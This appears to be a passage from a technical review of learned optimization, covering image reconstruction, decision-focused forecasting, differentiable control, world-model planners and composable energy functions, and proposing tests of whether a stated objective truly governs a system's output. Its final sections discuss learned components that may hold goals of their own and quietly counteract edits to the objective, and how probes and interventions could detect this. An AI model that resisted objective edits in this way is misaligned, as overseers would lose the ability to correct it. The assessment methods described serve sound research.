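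Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The images (5, 5), (9, 1) and (0, 10) all fit exactly. The data-fit step adds the same number to both pixels, so it can correct their sum but can't change their difference. If the two pixels start out equal, any difference in the final image comes from the learned part.

With a step size of 0.5, a data-fit step brings the sum to exactly 10. If the network adds 4 to the first pixel of the image (5, 5), the sum becomes 14, so the next data-fit step subtracts 2 from each pixel and returns (7, 3). This step undoes the network's change to the sum but keeps its change to the difference between the pixels.

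In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) describe the general case, in which every image is the sum of a measured component, A⁺Ax, and an unmeasured component, (I − A⁺A)x. A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which returns the smallest image that fits a set of measurements. For (9, 1), the components are (5, 5) and (4, −4), and the scanner can't detect the second because its pixels add up to zero. Bhadra and colleagues also count a pattern as unmeasured if the scanner records it too faintly, because recovering a pattern recorded at a thousandth of its strength multiplies the noise by a thousand.

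They use "hallucination" for false structure that comes from a method's assumptions about what images look like. Anyone who has the measurements can check the measured component for such errors by comparing it with A⁺y. Checking the unmeasured component requires the true image, which a hospital doesn't have. A data-fit constraint can repair the measured component but has no effect on the unmeasured one.

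Bhadra and colleagues simulated scans with a third of the usual measurements to see when hallucinations appear. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on 2,500 images of adult brains. On new adult images, it hallucinated visibly less than two methods that use no training images. But on images from children with epilepsy, taken with different scanners, it lost this advantage and produced false structures.

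The U-Net had no data-fit step, so this experiment doesn't measure how often unrolled networks hallucinate. But the two comparison methods did fit the data explicitly, and they still reproduced one false structure caused by an error the experimenters had added to the measurements. A data-fit step enforces agreement with the measurements and the assumed matrix A, even when either is wrong.

The unmeasured component that training produces depends on the outer loss. The review *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) notes that we can interpret the output of an unrolled network trained end to end as a Bayes estimator. With squared error as the loss, this is the average of all the images that could have produced the measurements, weighted by how likely they are given the training data. If 80% of the training images with a sum of 10 are (9, 1) and the rest are (1, 9),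 the reconstruction with the lowest average squared error is (7.4, 2.6). It has the measured sum, but no training image looks like it. A patient whose true image is (1, 9) gets the same reconstruction as one whose true image is (9, 1). In this example, the constraint view is right about the sum of the pixels, and the decoder view is right about their difference.

### Running a reconstruction for longer

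Keeping the data-fit term fixed doesn't make the learned part, R, work with a different number of steps. Gilton and colleagues tested unrolled networks on MRI scans with an eighth of the usual measurements. When they ran a network for more steps than in training, image quality dropped markedly and severe artifacts appeared. Training a network to run for only a few steps and then running it until it converged also worked poorly. R had learned to produce a good image at a particular step, much as the one-number system learned to pass through 3 on its way to 5.

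Gilton and colleagues instead used implicit differentiation to train equilibrium models to produce a good image when the procedure converges. These models matched the unrolled networks' image quality with the same computation and exceeded it with slightly more. Users could also choose when to stop the procedure.

Coming to rest doesn't guarantee that the image fits the scan, however. In the formula above, the process stops where the data-fit correction and R cancel out, so the fit is exact only if R is zero there. *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of methods for sharpening MRI images, gives another common form, in which the network acts after the correction:

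x(k+1) = R(x(k) + γAᵀ(y − Ax(k)))

If R returns (9, 3) for every input, the system converges to (9, 3) from every starting point, even though those pixels add up to 12 instead of the measured 10. One more data-fit step would give (8, 2) and restore the sum. Designers who want the output to agree with the measurements therefore need to end with a data-fit step or check the remaining misfit. They also have to decide how close the fit should be, because an exact fit to a noisy scan reproduces the noise.

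*i-DEQ* (2026), which proposes a more stable equilibrium model for restoring images, describes equilibrium models as still hard to deploy, partly because they need many iterations to converge. Another option is to train R separately as a general-purpose noise remover. Gilton and colleagues point out that R can then work with a new scanner matrix without retraining, but may need far more training images to match the accuracy of a network trained end to end.

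### Forecasts trained for decisions

Many businesses predict unknown numbers, such as tomorrow's prices, and use a solver to find the best decision for those predictions. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the quality of the decision instead of the accuracy of the prediction.

Suppose a solver has to choose between two projects with true values of 10 and 9. With predicted values of 1,000 and 0, the solver still chooses the better project. Predictions of 9.4 and 9.6 are each wrong by only 0.6, but they lead the solver to choose the worse project and lose 1 in value. This loss relative to the best decision is called regret. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) cites such errors near a decision boundary as a reason to train on decisions, and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, also stresses that better predictions don't necessarily produce better decisions.

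Regret is hard to train on directly because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A common substitute is the SPO+ loss, which rewards predictions that favor the right decision by a large enough margin. For the two projects, the loss is zero whenever the first prediction is at least 0.5 higher than the second. Both the true values and the predictions 1,000 and 0 meet this condition, so training on this loss does not favor the true values.

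The solver still guarantees that the decision obeys any rules the programmers wrote, such as a budget, and that it is the best decision for the predicted values. But the numbers labeled as predicted values may no longer estimate the true values. If a third project became available with a true and predicted value of 50, the solver would still choose the project with a predicted value of 1,000 and would lose 40.

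Mukherjee and Panda (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem in electricity trading in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*. A battery makes money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. If it wasted no energy and ended the day with the same charge it started with, adding the same amount to every price wouldn't change the best schedule. Buying at 5 and selling at 10 earns as much as buying at 1,005 and selling at 1,010. Their simulated battery lost 15% of the energy in each cycle, so the overall price level mattered, but only slightly.

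In tests on prices from the Indian Energy Exchange, raising every price forecast by 573 rupees per megawatt-hour lowered the average SPO+ loss by less than 20 rupees a day, out of about 5,500. Because the loss was so insensitive to the overall price level, one decision-focused forecaster's predictions were about 2,450 rupees too high on average in the first test year. It had received 150 training steps at each update, and with 5,000 steps the error fell to about 430 rupees. The full loss, which also included a squared-error term, was lowest when forecasts were only 34 rupees too high, so most of the error came from incomplete training. As the market changed, a regression trained for accuracy adjusted its baseline quickly, but the decision-focused forecaster hardly did.

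Such an error may seem harmless because the battery's schedule barely depends on the price level. It can become expensive when someone adds a sensible rule after training. Indian regulators cap the price of electricity, so Mukherjee and Panda lowered any forecast above the cap to the cap before giving it to the solver. This can only bring each forecast closer to the real price, but it can make the decision worse, as their example with two periods shows:

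| | Price when buying | Price when selling | Forecast spread | Actual profit after costs of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 5 | 10 | | |
| Original forecast | 7 | 14 | 7, so the battery trades | 1 |
| Forecast capped at 10 | 7 | 10 | 3, so the battery stays idle | 0 |

The cap lowers the forecast's mean squared error from 10 to 2 but eliminates the profit. The original forecast has an SPO+ loss of zero, so training wouldn't have changed it. The forecast was useful only if the solver received it unaltered, but the cap was applied as if the forecast were an ordinary price.

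Training on the capped forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem. A small change to a forecast above the cap doesn't change the capped value, so that forecast contributes no gradient. Training could still correct such forecasts through parameters they share with forecasts below the cap, but this wasn't enough in the first test year, when the version trained this way forecast about 2,640 rupees too high.

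### Keeping forecasts accurate

Adding a squared-error term to the training loss trains the forecaster to match real prices as well as produce good schedules. In Mukherjee and Panda's analysis, the price level that minimized the combined loss was 235 rupees too high when the term had a weight of 0.1, and 34 rupees too high when it had a weight of 1.

A more direct method, called anchoring, takes the day's average price from a separate model trained for accuracy. Decision-focused training then determines only how prices vary around that average, so it can't shift the overall level. In the first test year, with 150 training steps, an anchored forecaster had a regret of 486,000 rupees per megawatt of battery capacity, compared with 660,000 and 695,000 for two versions without anchoring. An ordinary regression had an even lower regret of 445,000.

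In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) use the gradient of the prediction loss to steer decision-focused training, and reduce the gradient's influence as training goes on. They report lower regret and more stable training. But because that influence declines, their method doesn't hold the final forecasts to any particular level of accuracy.

In some markets, decision-focused training may not be worth the loss of readable forecasts. Over 1,158 later days, Mukherjee and Panda's best decision-focused forecaster had an annual regret of 289,000 rupees per megawatt, compared with about 242,000 for an equal-weight average of three ordinary forecasts. The difference is 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of prices, and longer training didn't close it. Training on decisions had some benefit, since one decision-focused forecaster slightly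 beat the regression it had started from, with a regret of 309,000 rather than 317,000. Mukherjee and Panda limit their conclusion to the five versions they tested, and mention another 2026 study of energy storage, by Alkhulaifi and colleagues, that reports strong results for the approach.

### Learning a controller by imitation

Model-predictive control is a standard way to operate vehicles, robots and industrial plants. The controller uses a model of the dynamics to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, finds the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out the first action and plans again. In *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018), Amos and colleagues made this procedure trainable. They compute gradients at the solution the solver converges to and use them to adjust the dynamics model, the cost or both until the controller's actions match an expert's.

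Matching actions needn't recover the true dynamics. Suppose an object's next position is ax + bu, where x is its position and u is the action, and a controller that looks one step ahead minimizes

½(ax + bu)² + ½u²

The controller's best action is −abx/(1 + b²). This equals −x/2 both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 1.25 and b = 2, so the two controllers act identically in every position. But from x = 1, the first predicts a next position of 0.5 and the second predicts 0.25. Suppose a safety rule forbids a next position above 0.3. If the first model is true, checking the rule with the second would wrongly accept the action. LeCun's guardrails, which score predicted states, would have the same weakness. The actions don't determine the cost function either, because doubling both of its terms changes no action.

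A longer plan gives training more information, since later actions depend on the states that the model predicts. Amos and colleagues tried five-step plans on a problem with linear dynamics and a known cost, starting from eight random guesses at the dynamics. Four runs recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly. The other four got stuck in local minima of the imitation loss, with models far from the true dynamics. Imitation remained imperfect in those runs, so the designers could at least have noticed a problem.

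Further experiments involved controlling a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The learner was given the correct equations, with only a few quantities unknown, such as mass, length and gravity. In many cases, training recovered the true cost function and dynamics, and in nearly every case the controller was better at imitation than a general neural network trained on the same data. These results are encouraging for the constraint view, but people had supplied most of the structure, which left much less room for a misleading model than a large neural network would.

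In another pendulum experiment, Amos and colleagues gave the learner equations that left out the friction and wind acting on the expert's pendulum, so it could not learn the correct model. They compared imitation training with system identification, the usual method of fitting a model to observed changes in state. System identification predicted the next state slightly better, but imitation training copied the expert better. Imitation training had set the unknown quantities in the equations to values that suited the task rather than values that best described the pendulum. Amos and colleagues consider this a benefit because engineers usually want a model to use for some task, but it is less of a benefit to someone who wants to check a plan by reading the model's predictions.

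*Differentiable Implicit Layers* (2020) gives a more favorable result for a linear problem, where training on the observed controls alone recovered both the true dynamics and the true cost. Designers can also train for prediction accuracy, as *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2020) does by adding a penalty for next-state prediction errors to the imitation loss. In the one-step example, this penalty would distinguish the two models immediately, because the wrong one misses the observed position by 0.25. According to the paper, imitation may succeed without the penalty, but the penalty can be important for stability.

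Whatever training does to the model, the solver can still enforce limits on the robot's actions, such as a maximum motor force. But as with the constraint-enforcing layers discussed earlier, a limit on where the robot ends up is only as reliable as the model's prediction of its position.

### Plans that exploit a world model

Newer planners use learned world models. Because these models are differentiable, a planner can start with random actions and improve them by gradient descent. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) examines why this often fails. LeCun, a co-author, has proposed AI systems that would plan in a similar way.

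The world model was trained only to predict the next state, with no gradients from the planner. A frozen pretrained network turned images into states. Training therefore couldn't have fitted the model to the planner's steps. Even so, gradient descent found action sequences that reached the goal according to the model but not in the simulator. On a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell as planning continued, while the true distance did not.

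The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences and then samples more that resemble the best ones, showed almost no such gap with the same model. Gradient descent can follow the model's gradients into regions where the model's predictions are wrong, which seems to happen less when a planner only compares samples. In this case, whether a low objective meant a good plan depended on the optimizer.

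Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the model. First, they ran the planner's actions in the simulator and trained the model on the recorded outcomes. Second, they used adversarial training, making small changes to states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then training the model to predict the original next state. The table gives success rates.

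| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After training on corrected plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Getting past a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing an object | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Moving an arm to a target | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on corrected plans shows the model the mistakes that the planner exploits, but it didn't reduce the gap between predicted and actual results, and it didn't improve success in two of the three tasks tested. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data is not enough and that the shape of the optimization landscape matters. Adversarial training smoothed the landscape and narrowed the gap, and gradient planning then matched or beat CEM on these four tasks in about a tenth of the time.

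The smoothness can make the model less accurate. If an action of 1.0 moves an object to position 1.0, then an action of 1.1 should move it to 1.1, but adversarial training may teach the model to predict 1.0 for both. Small distortions of this kind seem to help the planner, while larger changes to the states and actions can worsen performance. Six of the seven tasks were simulations, and Agrawal and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the method would run reliably and fast enough on real hardware. A higher success rate also doesn't rule out remaining errors that a planner could exploit, especially a stronger one.

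### Training the planner and its objective together

*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) describes a system that learns an energy for a whole future trajectory, given the recent past and a goal, instead of predicting one state at a time. The system turns random noise into a plan in two gradient steps. After each step, a small learned network called a projector moves the plan back towards states like those in the training data. Outer training uses the same procedure and compares the result of each step with a real trajectory. Gradients pass back through each step, but not from the second step to the first.

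In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the system succeeded 95% of the time after training on a narrow set of demonstrations, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. After training on more varied but clumsier demonstrations, it reached 98%, compared with 99% for the best earlier method. When Vélez García and colleagues trained a version without the projector on the varied data, success fell to 50%, so a gradient step on the learned energy was not enough by itself to plan reliably.

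The projector doesn't receive the goal, so information about the goal can reach the plan only through the energy's gradient. As in Finn and Levine's construction, this makes the gradient step necessary but doesn't show that the energy is a good measure of a plan's quality. The optimizer also can't search much in two steps. The first step is trained to turn noise into something close to a finished trajectory, so the gradient at the starting point must already encode much of the plan. This is close to what the decoder view predicts.

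Vélez García and colleagues describe the energy as a way to verify plans, and say their approach avoids exploiting model errors. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, they don't measure the difference between what the energy predicts and what happens. Their system creates 768 candidate plans and chooses from those with the lowest energy. Success was about the same whether it used the single best plan or chose from the best 100, which suggests that small differences in energy are a poor guide to which plan is better. They don't report what happens when the system chooses from all 768 without using the energy.

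How often the system replans affects success much more. The figures above come from a system that made a new plan after every action. With the narrow demonstrations, success fell to 64% when the system carried out four actions before replanning, and to 10% when it carried out sixteen. With the varied demonstrations, success was still 90% at four actions. Some of the decline may come from the separate network that turns planned states into actions, or from random disturbances. Either way, a low-energy plan was much more reliable for the next action than for the next sixteen, and a good part of the system's reliability came from the new observations it received between plans.

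## Tests that would tell the two views apart

To test whether the stated objective determines a finished system's answers, an assessor can change the optimizer or the objective while keeping the learned parts fixed. Retraining those parts would let them adapt to the change.

The decoder view makes different predictions depending on how the learned parts encode the answer. Training may have fitted the landscape to one schedule, so that the optimizer happens to be at the right answer when it stops. Or it may have produced a wrapped predictor, in which a network computes the answer and the landscape has its minimum at that answer.

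| Change | Constraint view | Decoder view: landscape fitted to one schedule | Decoder view: wrapped predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | The answer stays the same or improves | The answer gets worse as the energy falls | The answer stays the same or improves |
| Another starting point | The same answer, or one that scores about as well | A worse answer | The same answer |
| Another optimizer that lowers the energy as far | The same answer, or one that scores about as well | A worse answer | The same answer |
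| An edit to one term | The answer moves to the minimum of the edited objective | The answer may move, but not to the new minimum | The answer stays the same, unless the network has learned to respond to the edit |

### Three systems that output 2

Suppose three systems start from 0, take five steps of size 0.1, and output the right answer, 2. Their energies are:

- A: E = 5(y − 2)²
- B: E = −4y
- C: E = 5(y − f(x))², where f is a network that returns 2 for this input

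In A and C, the slope is ten times the distance from 2, so the first step lands on 2 and the other four stay there. In B, the slope is −4 everywhere, so each step adds 0.4 and the fifth reaches 2.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten steps | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Start at 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest energy among whole numbers from −10 to 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

These tests expose B, but replacing five steps of size 0.1 with ten steps of size 0.05 would not. Both cover the same distance in B, so B would output 2 again.

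Every system fails when the steps are too large. With five steps of size 0.2, A and C jump back and forth between 0 and 4 before stopping at 4, where B also ends. The assessor can find the fault by comparing energies. In A, the energy is 20 at 4 and 0 at 2, so the optimizer has failed to minimize a good objective. In B, the energy is −16 at 4 and −8 at 2, so the objective itself scores the wrong answer as better.

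For this input, the energies of A and C are the same function of y, so A and C give the same results in every test, whichever optimizer is used. To tell them apart, an assessor has to find out where the 2 comes from.

### Editing a term

Suppose A's energy is the sum of a hand-written term, 3(y − 4)², which sets a goal of 4, and a learned term, 2(y + 1)². The sum equals 5(y − 2)² plus a constant, and its minimum is the weighted average of 4 and −1:

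(3 × 4 + 2 × (−1))/5 = 2

In C, the goal of 4 is just one of the inputs to f.

If the assessor changes the goal to 9, A's formula predicts an answer of (27 − 2)/5 = 5, and A outputs 5. C's answer depends on what f does with the new goal. If f ignores it, C still outputs 2. Raising the goal by 5 raises A's answer by 3, so A's answer changes by 60% as much as the goal.

If the goal varied during training, f may have learned to return 5 in this case, and C would pass. A better edit is one that training never included, such as a new kind of term.

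*Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation* (2022) describes a robot controller with an objective like A's. The hand-written part of the objective penalizes control effort, distance from the goal, and coming within a set margin of an obstacle. The learned part adds a cost that depends on the context. An assessor could widen the margin and measure whether the robot keeps the extra distance. If it doesn't, the learned cost may be outweighing the obstacle penalty.

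Changing the goal can fail for a more ordinary reason. Many planners look only a few steps ahead and use a learned value function to estimate the cost of the remaining steps. That estimate is specific to one goal, so if someone changes only the goal term, the value function will still steer the planner towards the old goal. *ABC-LMPC* (2020), which presents a controller that learns from its own earlier attempts, handles a new goal by redefining the value function and reusing data from those attempts. A planner that ignores a new goal may therefore only need a new value function.

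### Adding learned energies together

Adding two learned energies is a more demanding edit, because the sum can require an answer that neither energy would produce alone. But some sums are too easy to be good tests. Du, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* that energies can reproduce any image made by pasting together the outputs of direct networks, each in its own region. Their construction uses a squared distance to each network's output, which makes it a set of wrapped predictors. A system that correctly combines a cup on the left with a plate on the right could therefore be only a set of wrapped predictors too.

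A better test uses requirements that each allow several answers. Suppose one requirement accepts 1 or 5 and another accepts 5 or 7. Energies that measure the requirements are low at every acceptable answer, so their sum is lowest at 5. Two wrapped predictors might instead predict 1 and 7. The sum of their energies, (y − 1)² + (y − 7)², is lowest at 4, which satisfies neither requirement.

Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, ran a test much like this on the N-Queens puzzle. They trained a network on the individual rows of one solved 8-by-8 board, then summed its energies over all the rows, columns and diagonals of an empty board. Of the 100 boards this system produced, 97 were valid, compared with 41 for the best other method. The network scores one line at a time, so it can't compute a finished board before the optimizer starts. Each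 row also has eight acceptable positions for its queen, and averaging several of them wouldn't give a valid row.

Oarga and Du didn't pass gradients through the optimizer, so this result doesn't show whether energies trained through the optimizer would combine as well. Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*. They first trained an energy for single lines by contrasting valid lines with invalid ones, then refined it by passing gradients through a solver working on whole 8-by-8 boards. For other board sizes, they added up the same energy over a different number of lines, with no further training. The system ran the solver from one or more random starts and kept the lowest-energy result.

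| Board | Valid boards, one start | Valid boards, 64 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 4% | 96% |
| 8 by 8 (used in training) | 13% | 100% |
| 9 by 9 | 6% | 100% |
| 10 by 10 | 4% | 82% |

The landscape can't have stored a solution for a 10-by-10 board, because training included only 8-by-8 boards. So an energy can keep its meaning under this kind of edit even after training has adjusted it through the optimizer. But the network scored only one line at a time, so training had little room to store a whole answer in it. An energy network that scores the entire board at once might do worse.

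Du and colleagues also trained energies through an optimizer, but passed gradients back only one step at a time. An encoder divides an image into components, each of which defines an energy, and descent on the sum of these energies rebuilds the image. They could then combine components from different photographs of faces, or from models trained on different datasets. The rebuilt image alone is weak evidence, since the encoder has already seen the original. The recombined images are more informative because no encoder had received them.

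### When a good objective gives the wrong answer

An edited system can fail even if every term means what it says. Roketlishvili and colleagues prove this with a pair of terms like these:

E = (y² − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)²

The first term is lowest at 1 and −1 and the second is lowest at 1, so an assessor would predict an answer of 1, where the energy is 0. But gradient descent from −1 with small steps ends at about −0.95, where the energy is 0.39, because the sum has a second local minimum there. Running the descent from several starting points and comparing the final energies would reveal the mistake.

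Oarga and Du's experiments show how much the optimizer can matter. With their energy function, five standard optimizers each found between 5 and 12 valid 4-by-4 boards in 100 attempts. Oarga and Du's own optimizer, which runs several guesses in parallel and repeatedly replaces high-energy guesses with copies of low-energy ones, found 99 with only eight guesses at a time. An assessor who had tried only the standard optimizers might have concluded that the energy function was meaningless.

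Roketlishvili and colleagues make each energy convex in the answer, so the sum of the energies is also convex and has no spurious local minima. When they ran Oarga and Du's optimizer on their trained energy, 128 parallel guesses did as well on 10-by-10 boards as 32 starts of the original solver. The constraint view predicts this result when someone substitutes another capable optimizer.

Even a convex energy can lead to an invalid board. The solver works with fractions, so it might put half a queen on each of two squares, and several such boards can have nearly the same energy. The system then has to round the fractions to whole queens. According to Roketlishvili and colleagues, this is why extra starts help. They suggest measuring how far one more solver step would move the answer. If the answer would move a lot, the solver hasn't finished. If the answer would hardly move but the final board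 is invalid, the fault lies in the rounding or the energy.

The assessor's prediction can also be wrong. Dai and Du explain that two energies trained on different conditions may both include the same background knowledge, which plain addition counts twice. Suppose typical answers are near 0, represented by the energy y²/2, and each of two conditions adds (y − 3)²/2. Models trained on one condition at a time have the energy

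y²/2 + (y − 3)²/2

Adding the two models gives a minimum at 1.5, but the correct combination subtracts one copy of y²/2, which moves the minimum to 2. This correction assumes that the conditions are independent once the answer is known.

Wang and Du added the gradients of two image classes without such a correction, which could partly explain why so few of the combined images showed both classes.

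The assessor also has to choose how much weight to give each energy. Trying many weights and reporting the best result would partly fit the objective to the test. Choosing the weights on some problems and testing them on others would be fairer.

### Ranking answers the optimizer never reached

Unrolled training uses the energy's slopes at the points the optimizer visits, so it may leave the energy badly wrong elsewhere. An assessor can check this by scoring answers from other sources with the energy, such as known solutions, slightly damaged solutions and the outputs of unrelated systems.

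This test can distinguish a wrapped predictor from an energy that measures a requirement. If 1 and 5 are both acceptable and 2 is wrong, a wrapped predictor that outputs 1 still gives 2 a lower energy than 5. In the simple case of A and C, however, only one answer is right, and the two systems rank all candidates identically.

Oarga and Du trained the slope of their energy function to turn noisy answers into correct ones. They say this doesn't guarantee that the correct answer has the lowest energy, so they added a contrastive loss. With both losses, the system produced 97 valid 8-by-8 boards out of 100, compared with 6 with the slope loss alone and none with the contrastive loss alone.

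The results for 10-by-10 boards allow a rough check of the energy that Roketlishvili and colleagues trained. If each start has an independent 4% chance of producing a valid board, then 64 starts will include at least one valid board about 93% of the time. Choosing the board with the lowest energy gave a valid board 82% of the time, whereas choosing at random would have succeeded 4% of the time. The energy therefore seems to distinguish valid from invalid boards quite well at a size it was never trained on. But the solver had reached all of these boards, so the result doesn't show how the energy ranks boards from other sources.

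Roketlishvili and colleagues also describe a way to look for bad answers that score well. For each pair of squares where two queens would attack each other, another solver searches for the lowest-energy board with queens on both squares. If the lowest energy among these invalid boards is 0.3 above the overall minimum, any solver that gets within less than 0.3 of the minimum must return a valid board. This is a much stronger guarantee than a good score on a sample of boards, but it applies to one puzzle at a time and requires a list of everything that can go wrong, which nobody has for a rule like "Do not injure anyone".

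### Comparing the objective with an independent measure

If an objective is meant to measure danger, the assessor can compare it with injuries, collisions or another measure that training didn't use. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reports a version of this test in simulation, where the true cost of unsafe behavior is known. The experimenters learned a cost function from feedback while training a simple robot, then froze the function and used it to train a four-legged robot from scratch to reach goals.

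Averaged over three runs, the four-legged robot trained with the learned cost earned a return of 1.20 and incurred a cost of 37.3, while one trained with the true cost earned 1.45 and incurred 40.9. The difference in cost is within the variation between runs, so the learned cost limited unsafe behavior about as well as the true cost, though the robot performed somewhat worse on the task.

The new robot had a different body and was trained separately, so the cost function's success can't have depended on fitting the first robot's movements. The experimenters had deliberately left information about the robot out of the cost function's inputs, which is a good precaution for anyone who wants an objective to keep working with a system other than the one it was trained with.

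Where no true cost is available, the independent measure may also be flawed. If people rate a plan's safety from the same camera images that the learned objective uses, both the ratings and the objective may fail to account for a person standing outside the frame. Agreement between the two measures is more convincing when they use different information.

### Predicting the answer before the optimizer runs

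C's answer exists before the first step, and anyone who knows where f is can read it. In a large network, it may be unclear which activations, if any, hold the answer. An assessor could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the activations just before the optimizer starts. This test seems to be rare in published work on learned energies, though Jenner and colleagues used a probe to find future moves in a chess network.

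A probe might solve an easy problem by itself, so the assessor should train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained network. If only the probe on the trained network succeeds, the learned parts probably do most of the computation. Sometimes skipping the optimizer and checking the answer is enough, as Johansson did when he decoded his encoder's output without any descent.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the optimizer might not use it. The assessor can check whether it does by replacing the information. If the assessor changes f's output in C from 2 to 7, the final answer becomes 7. In A, changing the learned term's target from −1 to 7 moves the answer only to 5.2, because the hand-written term's target is still 4.

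This test makes sense only as a matter of degree, because in any deterministic system the input, the learned parts and the starting point together fix the answer before the first step. The assessor wants to know how much computation remains. 3-SAT puzzles show the difference between fixing an answer and computing it. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied, where a clause lists three conditions and at least one must hold. With 20 variables there are over a million possible assignments, but checking one against 91 clauses is quick.

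Du and colleagues argue that an energy function, which only has to check an answer, can be easier to learn than a network that has to find one. Their argument concerns the hardest problems, and a few descent steps can't do an exponential amount of work either. Still, it is a reason to test the system on problems too large for its learned parts to solve in a single pass. If the system solves them, the optimizer is probably contributing.

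### What can distort the results

Retraining can hide a system's dependence on its optimizer. For example, Liu and colleagues' models succeeded when trained with gradient ascent, but a model trained with descent might still fail if switched to ascent. Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. Oarga and Du trained an energy on single 3-SAT clauses and added up one energy per clause to solve whole formulas. After fine-tuning on complete formulas, the system solved 91 of 100 formulas with 20 variables. Without fine-tuning, it solved 57, which is the better measure of how well the separately learned energies combine.

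Tests inside the training range prove little. Models trained with random step sizes should tolerate different step sizes, because they were trained to do so. A change can also look more unusual than it is. Wang and Du started their image generator from partly noised photographs instead of pure noise. At one intermediate noise level, the generator had a Fréchet inception distance of 20.2, as good as a flow-matching model that was told the noise level. A flow-matching model without that information did much worse, at 164.2. The starting point was unfamiliar for the optimizer, but the network had been trained on mixtures of image and noise in every proportion.

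Testing outside the training range has the opposite problem, because it may disturb several things at once. Oarga and Du's system, trained on formulas with at most 20 variables, solved only 43 of 100 formulas with 50 variables. The larger formulas are harder to search, and their landscapes may also contain more false valleys. Larger problems aren't always harder, though. In Roketlishvili and colleagues' results, the 6-by-6 board needed more starts than the 9-by-9 board, probably because the smaller board has only four solutions.

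A system may also pass tests on familiar inputs and behave differently elsewhere. Suppose A's learned term has a weight of 2 in ordinary cases and 27 in an unfamiliar one. In the unfamiliar case, the answer moves from 2 to −0.5, and only 10% of a change in the goal reaches the answer. Testing only ordinary cases would not reveal this. An assessor can search for inputs that make the learned term dominate, or the designers can cap the term's slope so that it never dominates.

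### An objective can govern the output and still cause harm

Suppose A's answer is a drug dose in milligrams, and the objective measures how well the dose relieves pain. The system gives 2 milligrams with any capable optimizer, from any starting point. Its energy ranks other doses correctly, agrees with patients' own reports of pain, and responds to edits as the formula predicts, so the system passes every test. If 2 milligrams also damages the liver, the system will reliably cause harm, because nobody included liver damage in the objective. The tests can show that the objective determines the answer and measures what it is meant to measure, but someone still has to decide whether it is a good objective.

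The tests also do not establish that the learned parts have no goals of their own. The look-ahead in chess networks shows that planning can develop outside a hand-written search. To call a learned part an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an assessor would need evidence that it compares several possible outcomes and selects those that score high on some internal objective.

One sign would be a learned part that counteracts edits to the stated objective. In A, raising the goal from 4 to 9 should move the answer from 2 to 5 if the learned term's target stays at −1. If the target moved to −8.5, the answer would stay at 2. With a goal of 6, the target would have to move to −4 to keep the answer at 2. If the target kept shifting by whatever amount preserved the same outcome, even in situations unlike those in training, that would suggest that something in the learned part favors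 that outcome.

A more innocent explanation is that the right answer in the training data was always 2, whatever the goal, so training rewarded exactly these adjustments. To test this, the assessor could look for an internal representation of the favored outcome and change it. If the learned part then worked towards the new outcome by any available route, including routes it had never used in training, that would be much stronger evidence of goal-directedness than if it only repeated a familiar correction.
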